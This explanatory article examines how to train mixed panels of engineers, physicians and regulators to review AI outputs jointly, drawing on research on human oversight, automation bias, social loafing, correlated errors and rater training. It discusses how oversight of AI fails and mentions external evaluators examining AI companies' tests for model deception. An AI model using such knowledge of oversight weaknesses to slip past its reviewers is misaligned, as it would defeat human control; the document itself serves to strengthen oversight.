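# Training Reviewers from Different Backgrounds and Institutions to Judge AI Outputs Together

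## What joint review of AI outputs requires

In joint review, two or more people examine the same AI output, or parts of the same case, and are jointly responsible for one decision about it. The reviewers may share a profession and an employer, but often they form a heterogeneous panel, whose members differ in expertise, employer, language, culture or values. Hospitals, AI companies and public authorities have reasons to set up such panels, since the people who know how a model works seldom know the patient or the law. Training for these panels borrows from older fields, such as the training of flight crews and medical teams, and it has to work even when nobody on the panel knows for certain which answer is right.

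The example throughout is a medical assistant, an AI model that a company built to draft answers to hospital staff's questions about treatments and doses. Three people must release or hold each draft before it reaches the ward: an engineer from the developer, a physician from the hospital and an evaluator from a government body. Suppose the draft recommends a dose of a blood thinner for an elderly patient with weak kidneys. The engineer knows that the model tends to ignore laboratory values in an unusual format, the physician knows the patient, and the evaluator has seen the model's errors at other hospitals. The guideline doesn't cover this combination of conditions, so none of them can look up the correct dose, and the patient is waiting.

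### Human oversight and its four conditions

The three are carrying out a form of human oversight. In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what that term should mean. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines it as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. The seminar's legal working group noted that legal criteria alone cannot fix how much reduction is sufficient. That takes a judgement about values, so a panel has to decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can tell whether it is doing its job. Under this definition, training is one of the things that make oversight possible, along with good design and a suitable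 organisation, but is not itself oversight.

The seminar also adopted four conditions for effective oversight, which come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. An overseer can know enough and still be unsure about a good deal. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or the workplace routinely ignores their objections. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. People cannot do this when they are short of sleep, or when the job is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human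 Oversight of AI* (2025), which reports on workshops about the design of oversight work, connects self-control with a stimulating task and some autonomy for the overseer.

The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Good people can fail to meet it when they have competing duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness in an AI hiring tool and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when fairness would mean inviting candidates who look weaker on paper. An engineer whose employer wants the medical assistant on the market by Friday is in a similar position.

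All four conditions come in degrees, and what is enough for one use may be too little for another. On this account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. Sterz and colleagues think training could in principle improve each of the four.

They wrote the conditions for one overseer, and a panel complicates them. The physician may see that a dose is dangerous but be unable to change the model, while the engineer can change the model but can't judge the dose. The panel has both epistemic access and causal power, but no member has enough of both, so oversight depends on what the members communicate to each other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, accordingly count coordination as part of the capability to intervene, along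 with authority, skill and willingness. They also think that oversight will often have to be spread across people and organisations to work.

Spreading responsibility across several reviewers risks diffusing it, with each person counting on the others to act. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk in the case of a hiring system with two designated overseers. The philosophical account offers limited help because, for simplicity, it leaves out the responsibility of a group as such, though it allows several people to be responsible for the same risk. There is also some evidence that people without a real say feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight whose scenario involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. If the same holds for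 panels, which the experiment did not test, a physician whose two colleagues routinely outvote her may gradually stop checking the drafts carefully.

### Why reviewers from different institutions meet

European law requires a second reviewer for matches made by remote biometric identification systems. These systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database, and a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the text of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, the deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement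 is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The two people need not talk to each other. *Recital 73*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows them to come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the system's operator. It can be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks. Disagreement is easy to handle under such a rule, because a single refusal blocks the action. That works when doing nothing is safe, but less well for the medical assistant, because delaying an answer may harm the patient. The three reviewers therefore can't rely on a standing default when they disagree, and have to find out which of them is right about this draft.

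A broader duty covers all high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI whose use could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The article does not specify what the training should contain. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must also suspend its use and inform both the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market. For the medical assistant, the hospital, the developer and the state would then be in contact about the same fault, though each would act in its own role.

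Neither duty applies yet, because an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed both from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so a medical assistant that is high-risk as part of a medical device would come under the later date.

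Outside reviewers have gained access to AI companies through voluntary commitments. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the content. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a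 biosecurity nonprofit, started in a tier where it needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says it offers model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The scope is narrower than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks on site to examine the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the internal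 messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published on 28 November 2026, welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

These disputes are mostly about what evaluators can learn. Evaluators have little influence over decisions at either company, because they can look inside and report on what they see but have no vote on whether a model ships. They examine the same system as the developer's staff, but the two groups aren't jointly responsible for a decision. The verifiers of a biometric match can work without ever meeting. The panel in the example goes further than either arrangement, and its members need skills that neither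 requires.

### What training could improve

Training can improve accuracy, agreement, speed and legitimacy, and a hospital that pays for it will want to know which of these to expect.

Accuracy is the share of drafts that the panel judges correctly, releasing the sound ones and holding the harmful ones. It can be hard to measure, since the outcome may come late or never. It's not clear that the word applies to questions of value, such as whether the assistant should mention an expensive treatment that the hospital doesn't offer. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study how AI could help people oversee AI, called humans "definitionally accurate" about human values. A critic objected that people give different answers in different contexts. The researchers conceded that the word might mislead, and proposed saying instead that humans are the source of information about human values, however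 hard it may be to elicit. On such questions, a trainer can teach reviewers to give reasons and notice when they contradict themselves, but has no answer key to mark them against.

Agreement is how often reviewers give the same judgement. It is a poor substitute for accuracy, but a tempting one because it is much easier to measure.

In a hypothetical example, a panel of three reviews 100 drafts, and a later audit establishes which of them deserved release. Each reviewer, judging alone, gets 85 right. All three misjudge the same three drafts, and each makes 12 other errors that neither colleague makes. Any two reviewers therefore agree on 76 drafts. If the majority decides, the panel gets 97 right, because it is wrong only on the three drafts that everyone misjudged.

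Now the three attend an alignment session, a meeting where reviewers agree on common standards. The engineer argues well, and all three adopt the engineer's rule, which is to release a draft if the dose matches the guideline it cites. They then give the same verdict on every draft, so agreement between any two rises from 76% to 100%. The panel's accuracy falls from 97% to 85%, because no one now objects to the engineer's 15 errors. The physician used to catch the cases in which the guideline did not suit the patient, but under the new rule she approves them. Each individual reviewer is exactly as accurate as before, so testing them separately would not reveal the loss. The usual statistics that correct agreement for chance would not reveal it either, because reviewers whose verdicts always coincide get a perfect score whether they are right or wrong.

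Training can also improve a panel's judgments while making its members disagree more. For example, a physician who learns to recognise a new kind of dosing error will disagree with her colleagues more often, and the panel will benefit if they listen to her.

Speed is the time from draft to decision. Delaying a draft can harm the patient, so a slow panel may do damage even when its verdicts are correct. But Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine an overseer's knowledge of the situation and, in extreme cases, their power to act, so a panel may be faster only because it checks less.

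A decision has legitimacy when the people it affects have good reason to accept it, including those who would have decided otherwise. This depends partly on who chose the reviewers and whether dissenting reviewers got a hearing. According to Reuters, experts have questioned the independence of the embedded evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. Evaluators could face that objection even if they were right every time, and a panel with faultless procedures can still release a dangerous dose.

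### Coordination, cohesion and shared cognition

Coordination means fitting together tasks that depend on one another. In the example, before the physician spends ten minutes on the dose, the engineer should check whether the model read the laboratory values. The evaluator needs to hear of a suspected fault early enough to compare it with reports from other hospitals. Somebody must also be responsible for telling the ward that an answer is on hold. A panel of excellent reviewers can still fail to coordinate, for instance when two of them check the same citation and nobody checks the patient's weight.

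Cohesion is the strength of the members' attachment to the group or to its task, and members can have one attachment without the other. The engineer and the physician may like each other but care little about the review, or they may avoid each other even though both care a great deal about patients. Reviewers from different institutions also bring loyalties to an employer or a profession. Some attachment probably helps, if only because it takes goodwill to listen patiently while a colleague explains a log file. But too much attachment to the group could make objecting feel rude.

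Shared cognition covers what the members understand in common and what they know about one another's knowledge. A shared mental model is a similar understanding of the task, the roles and how the team works. For example, all three reviewers take "hold" to mean that the draft waits for a second look, and not that the model is unfit for use. Transactive memory is the group's knowledge of who knows what. With it, the physician can leave the log files to the engineer, and the engineer knows whom to ask when a laboratory value looks odd. Neither requires the reviewers to share an opinion about the draft. The panel in the numerical example would have done better if its three reviewers had shared an understanding of what counts as harm and each looked for it in a different way.

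Most of the evidence on whether training improves any of this comes from people in aviation, medicine, personnel rating, grant review and forecasting who were not reviewing AI outputs. Work on AI oversight itself is so far largely conceptual. Sterz and colleagues reached their four conditions by argument. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for four uses of AI, which can expose a gap in the roles but can't show that trained reviewers do better than untrained ones. *Don't blame me* is an experiment on how responsible people feel, not on a method of training.

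How far the older findings apply to AI outputs is a matter of judgement. Langer and colleagues report that one working group at Dagstuhl described the human side of the problem, including collaboration, as "old human factors wine in a new bottle", which is a reason to expect many of the findings to apply. Gaube and colleagues point to differences in AI systems, where signs of trouble are often probabilistic, may drift over time, and sometimes appear only across many outputs, where a reviewer of single drafts will not see them. Lessons about hand-offs and roles seem more likely to apply than lessons about recognising a wrong answer.

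## Why a second reviewer may repeat the first one's error

A panel is useful partly because one member can catch what another misses. This happens less often when their mistakes overlap. People who review the same AI output may make the same mistakes because they see the same screen and advice, and because each knows that somebody else is checking too.

### What extra reviewers add

Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 20% of drafts, err independently, and decide by majority vote. The panel is wrong if exactly two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, or if all three do, which adds 0.2³ = 0.8%. The total is 10.4%, about half the error rate of one reviewer.

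Now suppose that in half the cases all three reviewers make the same judgement for the same reason, perhaps because each relies on the model's own summary of the laboratory values. In those cases the panel errs 20% of the time, just as a single reviewer would. In the other half it still errs 10.4% of the time, so it errs 15.2% of the time overall and loses half its advantage over a single reviewer. A panel of five would still err 12.9% of the time, and no panel of any size could get below 10%, because the shared cases alone contribute that much.

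There is a general formula for this, which Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use to explain why panels of AI judges disappoint. The variance of the share of reviewers in error is

(1/K) · e(1 − e) · [1 + (K − 1)r]

where K is the number of reviewers, e is the probability that any one of them errs, and r is the average correlation between the errors of two reviewers. If reviewers err independently, r is 0, and if they always err together, r is 1. The variance describes how much the share of mistaken reviewers swings from one draft to the next. With r at 0 it shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, so that about 20% of a large panel is wrong on any given draft and the majority is almost always right. With r at 1 the bracket equals K and cancels the 1/K, which leaves e(1 − e), the same as for one person. In the example of the half-shared judgements r is 0.5. The variance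 for three reviewers is then 0.107, against 0.053 if they were independent, and it can't fall below 0.08 however many people join.

The formula does not give the chance of a wrong majority, which also depends on how the errors cluster. In the earlier numerical example, the three reviewers' errors were slightly correlated (about 0.06), but the majority was wrong on only 3% of drafts, compared with 6.1% for three independent reviewers of the same quality. They did better because no draft was judged wrongly by exactly two of them. A hospital that audits its panel should therefore count the drafts that at least two reviewers got wrong, and treat a correlation only as a warning.

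Laddha and colleagues had small language models judge whether other models had answered test questions correctly, and formed every possible panel of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than its best member. If its members had made errors independently at their individual rates, the panel would have been right about 97% of the time. The judges were models with access to reference answers, so these numbers don't transfer to people. But they suggest that shared mistakes can cancel almost all the benefit of a vote, even when each judge is right nearly nine times in ten.

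UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, draws a related distinction between random and systematic errors in a post on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Asking people more often is enough to correct for their random errors. If they are systematically wrong about something, asking again produces the same wrong answer, so they have to be asked different questions. Having three reviewers all consider whether a dose matches the guideline is closer to repeating one question than to asking three different ones.

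A commenter on the post asked how anyone could check an assumption about human error rates without a source of true answers. The reply was that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers. The hospital has the same problem with r, which it can estimate only if someone re-examines a sample of drafts more thoroughly than the panel did. The sample should include unusual cases as well as routine ones because, as UK AISI points out, people who are seldom wrong on the questions they normally receive may still be wrong on the unusual ones that a debate produces.

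### Automation bias in two-person crews

Two reviewers can make the same error because both rely on the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the machine's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the same two categories for AI systems. The most relevant test of training comes from flight simulations in the 1990s.

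In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka first established that having an automated aid causes the omission errors. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced most events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and the others to about 84.

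Her second experiment tested whether adding another person would help. The 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 pairs. In a pair, both members were responsible for monitoring the system, but only the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right, so the students could have caught every wrong instruction by glancing at them.

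Crews received one of three kinds of training. The first group received normal training, which taught them that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. The second group learned that they must check. The third group learned this too, and was also taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half the crews in each group also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

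*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), published in an aviation psychology journal, found that pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of six, and neither the training nor the on-screen prompt changed that significantly. They averaged 3.25 commission errors out of six. Crews with normal training made 3.84, those ordered to verify made 3.31, and those told about automation bias made 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. The prompt again had no effect. Even the crews told about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions, minutes after the warning.

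There are two reasons to be careful with the result about pairs. First, the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experiment therefore compared a person working alone with a person who had a distracted helper, though this is realistic, since many reviewers of AI outputs also have other duties. Second, the participants were students earning course credit, and missing a gauge had no consequences for them.

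The finding is also a null result, and with 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. By a rough calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about one error out of six. If two people had each missed events independently at the overall rate of 31%, both would have missed the same event about 9% of the time, and omission errors would have fallen from 1.85 to roughly 0.6. The experiment would probably have detected a gain that large, but it could easily have missed a gain half that size. Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and individuals, so readers can't tell whether either group did slightly better. The result suggests that the second person helped much less than an independent check would have, and perhaps not at all.

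In a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias in a flight simulator, so the students' inexperience is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But all the pilots flew in crews of two, and none flew alone for comparison, so we can't tell from this study whether a second pilot helped.

In Skitka's experiment, explaining automation bias to people cut their commission errors by about a third compared with normal training, a reduction a hospital would welcome. None of her groups came close to zero errors, which fits the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's influential 2010 review that training cannot prevent automation bias, if that is taken literally. But their conclusion is too pessimistic as advice for someone planning a course. The experiment does not support training that simply tells people to check everything.

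The explanation may have reduced only one kind of error because a wrong instruction gives the operator an occasion to check, but nothing prompts a check when the aid gives no instruction. Knowing that omission errors exist does not tell the operator when to look for them. With the medical assistant, the corresponding failure would be a draft that is correct in every sentence but never mentions that the patient takes a second drug that interacts with the first.

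Training is also only one of several influences on automation bias. Kahn and colleagues sort the causes into those that lie with the user, the system's design and the surrounding organisation. They argue that interfaces contribute to the bias even in highly trained users such as airline pilots. In their comparison of two American air defence systems, the Army's rules and training for Patriot favoured trusting the system, while the Navy's for AEGIS favoured the human operator. If institutions do instil different habits of trust, the errors of a panel drawn from several institutions may be less correlated than those of three colleagues from one office, but neither Kahn and colleagues nor Skitka tested this.

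### Less effort when someone else is checking

Adding a second reviewer can also make the first one work less hard. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. For example, people pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly in a group. An experiment that Skitka cites found that loafing also affects attention. Members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Loafing tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague seems competent, and when one person's contribution duplicates another's. A double check can easily meet all three conditions.

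*Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports that people who monitored an automated system in pairs, and did not expect feedback on their own performance, cross-checked it less and found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone. Even when both partners' finds were combined, the pair had no advantage over one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair together found more failures than a single monitor. Expecting individual feedback also reduced loafing in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, a related study from Berlin.

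In those studies, both people watched at the same time. In many double checks, one person finishes before the next begins, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. The potential gain is large if one checker's objection is enough to stop an item. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of a checker who finds 70% of faulty components. A second checker of the same quality, working independently, would raise that to 91%, and a third to 97.3%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If three independent reviewers each hold back 10% of sound drafts, and one objection is enough, the panel holds back 27% of them.

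Whether two people check independently seems to depend on whether the second can see the first one's verdicts. In two earlier experiments, Cymek and Manzey had participants check product quality in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. Neither checker loafed when the second could not see the first one's verdicts. But when the second could see them and the first was highly reliable, the second checked substantially less, and did not use the time saved on the task for which they alone were responsible.

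Cymek's 2024 study repeated the comparison with a single task that resembled reading mammograms. Participants searched images for rare targets under slight time pressure. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one partner after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspectors did not know what the first had marked. They showed no sign of loafing, and people in teams searched longer, found more targets and raised more false alarms than people working alone. In the second experiment, inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent significantly less time searching than those who went first, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms.

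Pairs still caught more than individuals did in both of Cymek's experiments and in both of the chemical plant experiments. A sequential double check therefore seems worthwhile even when the second person puts in less effort. Showing the second person the first verdict lets them correct a colleague's false alarm, but gives them less reason to search where the colleague marked nothing. Consistent with this, a study of real mammogram readings that Cymek reports found slightly more cancers, but also slightly more false alarms, when the second radiologist didn't know the first one's diagnosis.

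People also adjust how carefully they check to what they learn about a colleague. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker had been highly reliable, but not when the first checker had been sloppy. In another experiment, some inspectors were told that their partner was very experienced, though the partner had found only 66% of the flaws. They performed no worse than inspectors who hadn't been told this, apparently because they could see the partner's mistakes. The risk for the panel therefore grows as its members prove reliable, because a physician who has seen the engineer be right on a hundred drafts has good reason to look less closely at the next one.

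None of these participants were reviewing AI-written text, and most of the evidence comes from laboratories. The closest evidence from hospitals is a handful of interview studies on double-checking drug doses, also covered in Cymek's review. The risks they report are that each person feels less responsible, that staff skip the second check when time is short, and that staff defer to whoever has more authority.

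### Groups and evaluators with an AI's answer in front of them

Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI model's advice when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Groups relied on the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, so discussion did not make people more selective about it. Groups were, however, more confident when they did overturn a wrong recommendation. This is direct evidence about people judging an AI's output together, but the task was a single prediction, and a panel reviewing a medical draft has more to assess.

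Groups may start at a disadvantage because each member has already seen the AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined how seeing an AI's answer affects people who then try to verify it. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how probable each answer was. Then they read an answer by GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half of them also received six questions, written by the same model, that were meant to guide their research.

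The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The group without guidance ended up correct on 74% of questions and the group with guidance on 73%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly, so someone who accepted every answer unread would have done as well as the people who spent 20 minutes on each.

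The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many looked for evidence against the AI's answer, found none in a field they didn't know, and concluded that the AI must be right. One leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. The guidance did little to counter this bias, perhaps because much of the guidance was poor. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

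Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. In the part that tested factual knowledge, participants did best when they didn't consult the model, and each further turn of conversation was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the model says. The strategy raises scores without anyone ever noticing a model error. It also makes reviewers' mistakes correlated, because everyone who follows it will accept any error the model makes outside their own knowledge.

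These experiments tested people working alone, most of them outside their field, and used a model that is now several years old. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that expert judges, easier questions or stronger methods might produce less bias. But an engineer checking a dose is in much the same position as their participants, and a physician checking a log file may be too.

Having reviewers commit to a view before they see the AI's only helps if they know something about the question. The participants did this, and it didn't protect them. Their first estimates averaged roughly 54% for the correct answer, little better than chance, so they had no basis for rejecting a fluent argument from GPT-4.

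### Matching the remedy to the error

Training is most likely to help when the contrary evidence is already in front of the reviewers. If the draft recommends a full dose and the chart next to it shows failing kidneys, a session on commission errors should make the three reviewers somewhat less likely to approve it. The session should explain the bias and how it produces errors, since telling people to verify did little in Skitka's experiment. The hospital shouldn't expect the session to prevent every such error, and it would have to find out for itself how long the effect lasts, because Skitka measured it straight after the training.

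Loafing calls for a change in how the work is arranged. The hospital could record each reviewer's verdict before that reviewer sees the others, and later tell each reviewer how their own verdicts turned out. Experiments on other kinds of checking support both measures. They slow the panel somewhat, and they don't settle how to combine three verdicts into one decision.

Having reviewers judge separately does not correct an error in the evidence they all see. Suppose the model has skipped a laboratory value in an unusual format, and the review screen shows the model's summary, which lists kidney function as normal. Three careful reviewers working separately would all approve the dose, and a course on automation bias would not help them, because nothing they can see contradicts the summary. To catch the error, someone has to open the laboratory system itself. The British Post Office's faulty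 accounting software produced errors that more people reading the same accounts would not have caught. Kahn and colleagues recount how 736 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement, because those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong.

Omissions are the hardest case, because neither the warning nor the second person reduced them in Skitka's experiment. Before she opens the draft, the physician could list the facts about this patient that should affect the dose, then check whether the draft addresses each one. This might help her notice omissions, but it hasn't been tested. The physician would have to make the list, because the engineer could make an equally independent one and leave out the patient's kidney function.

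## Teaching reviewers a common standard

Three reviewers can check the same chart separately and still disagree because they mean different things by "safe" or by a score of three out of five. The engineer may call a draft safe if it repeats the guideline correctly, while the physician may call it safe only if this patient can tolerate the dose. Frame-of-reference training aims to remove such differences by teaching raters a shared standard, using defined dimensions, example cases, practice ratings and feedback that compares their ratings with expert scores. Researchers on staff appraisal proposed it in 1981, after courses that warned raters about typical rating errors had produced inconsistent results.

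### One draft, step by step

Suppose the hospital trains its panel with an old draft about a blood thinner. The draft recommends the standard dose and quotes a guideline accurately. But the guideline also recommends a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function, which this patient's chart shows. A trainer can use this draft because, unlike the one in the opening example, it has a known answer.

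The trainer first defines the three dimensions on which reviewers will score a draft: whether the advice fits the patient, whether it is complete, and whether the cited sources support it. Reviewers score each dimension from 1 to 5. A 5 means there is nothing to correct, a 3 means the ward could correct the flaw itself, and a 1 means the flaw alone justifies holding the draft.

The trainer then presents anchor cases, which are older drafts that show what a given score looks like. A draft that recommends tablets for someone who can't swallow them might score a 3 on fit to the patient, because a nurse would notice and ask for another form of the drug. A draft that recommends a drug the patient is allergic to scores a 1. In each case, the trainer points out the sentence, or the missing sentence, that decides the score.

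The reviewers then rate the blood thinner draft alone and in writing, and compare their scores with the reference scores.

| Dimension | Engineer | Physician | Evaluator | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the patient | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Completeness | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Support from sources | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

On average, the engineer's scores are 2 points away from the reference scores, while the physician's and the evaluator's are each 1 point away. When they discuss the differences, they find that each went wrong for a different reason. The engineer read the guideline passage but didn't open the chart. The physician saw that the dose was dangerous and marked everything down, including the accurate quotation. Rating researchers call this halo, which means letting an overall impression affect the score on every dimension. The evaluator couldn't judge the dose and chose 3 to signal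 this, but a 3 on this scale means a small flaw. Adding a "cannot judge" box to the form would probably fix that problem better than training would.

Finally, the reviewers rate again, preferably with a new draft, because rescoring the old one would mostly test their memory. They have become more accurate if their scores move closer to the reference, but their scores can also move closer to one another without becoming more accurate.

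One common laboratory version of the course takes about 45 minutes, and the group discusses its ratings before the trainer announces the reference scores. That order seems better for a panel because reviewers have to defend their scores before they know who was right.

In an alignment session, reviewers compare their verdicts on past drafts and agree how to treat similar ones in future, often without reference scores. A session without these scores takes fewer resources and can cover drafts for which nobody knows the answer, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the reviewers share. Alignment differs from calibration, which concerns whether stated probabilities match how often events occur.

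The reference scores are also judgements. In research on staff appraisal, they often come from a few experienced raters who score a performance independently and then agree on a consensus. Critics have pointed out that these experts may disagree and that studies define the "true score" in different ways. A hospital could ask two pharmacists and a kidney specialist to score the training drafts, and give them the full record and plenty of time. If they still disagree about a draft, the trainer shouldn't make up a single score for it.

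### What happens to accuracy

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the early experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It compared frame-of-reference training with warning raters about errors, teaching them the dimensions alone, and teaching them to observe behaviour, and measured the effects on halo, leniency, the accuracy of ratings and the accuracy of observation. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

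Roch and colleagues found that the largest gains in accuracy appeared to be in behavioural accuracy, which concerns what raters observed, and differential accuracy, which reflects how well a rater tells stronger from weaker performers on each dimension. A reviewer can rank drafts correctly but still score them all too high or too low. For example, if the reference scores for three drafts are 1, 2 and 4, and a reviewer gives them 2, 3 and 5, the order is right but each score is one point too high. If the panel releases everything that scores 3 or more, this reviewer releases a draft that the experts would have held. A hospital therefore needs to check how closely its reviewers' scores match the reference scores, as well as how they rank drafts.

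An early experiment suggests why teaching the standard works better than teaching the errors. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, error training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not reduce leniency or improve accuracy, and people who took both rated less accurately than those who took only accuracy training. A likely explanation is that people who have heard about halo spread out their scores whether or not the person they are rating deserves it.

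Explaining automation bias did reduce commission errors in Skitka's experiment, but her participants could check the gauges for the correct answer. A rater who worries about halo has no correct answer to check, and needs to know what each score means.

The components of the training also have different effects. *Rater training*, a study in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested each separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The explanatory content increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group. According to the study, weak control groups in earlier research made it easy for training to look effective, so the gains in the meta-analyses may be somewhat too large. A hospital with only an hour for training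 should keep the lecture short and have its reviewers score as many drafts as possible, with feedback on each.

The clearest numbers come from grant review. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch or not watch an 11-minute training video. The video explained each value on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) nine-point scale, on which 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor, and defined minor, moderate and major weaknesses. Viewers also rated several example proposals before seeing the correct answers. The video therefore included most of frame-of-reference training, but not the group discussion.

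The professors then scored four short descriptions. One described a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, which should get a 5. Those who had seen the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. They also agreed more with one another. The intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when scores vary much more between descriptions than between the people rating them, was 0.89 with the video (95% interval 0.71 to 0.99) and 0.61 without it (0.32 to 0.96). These estimates are imprecise because there were only four descriptions.

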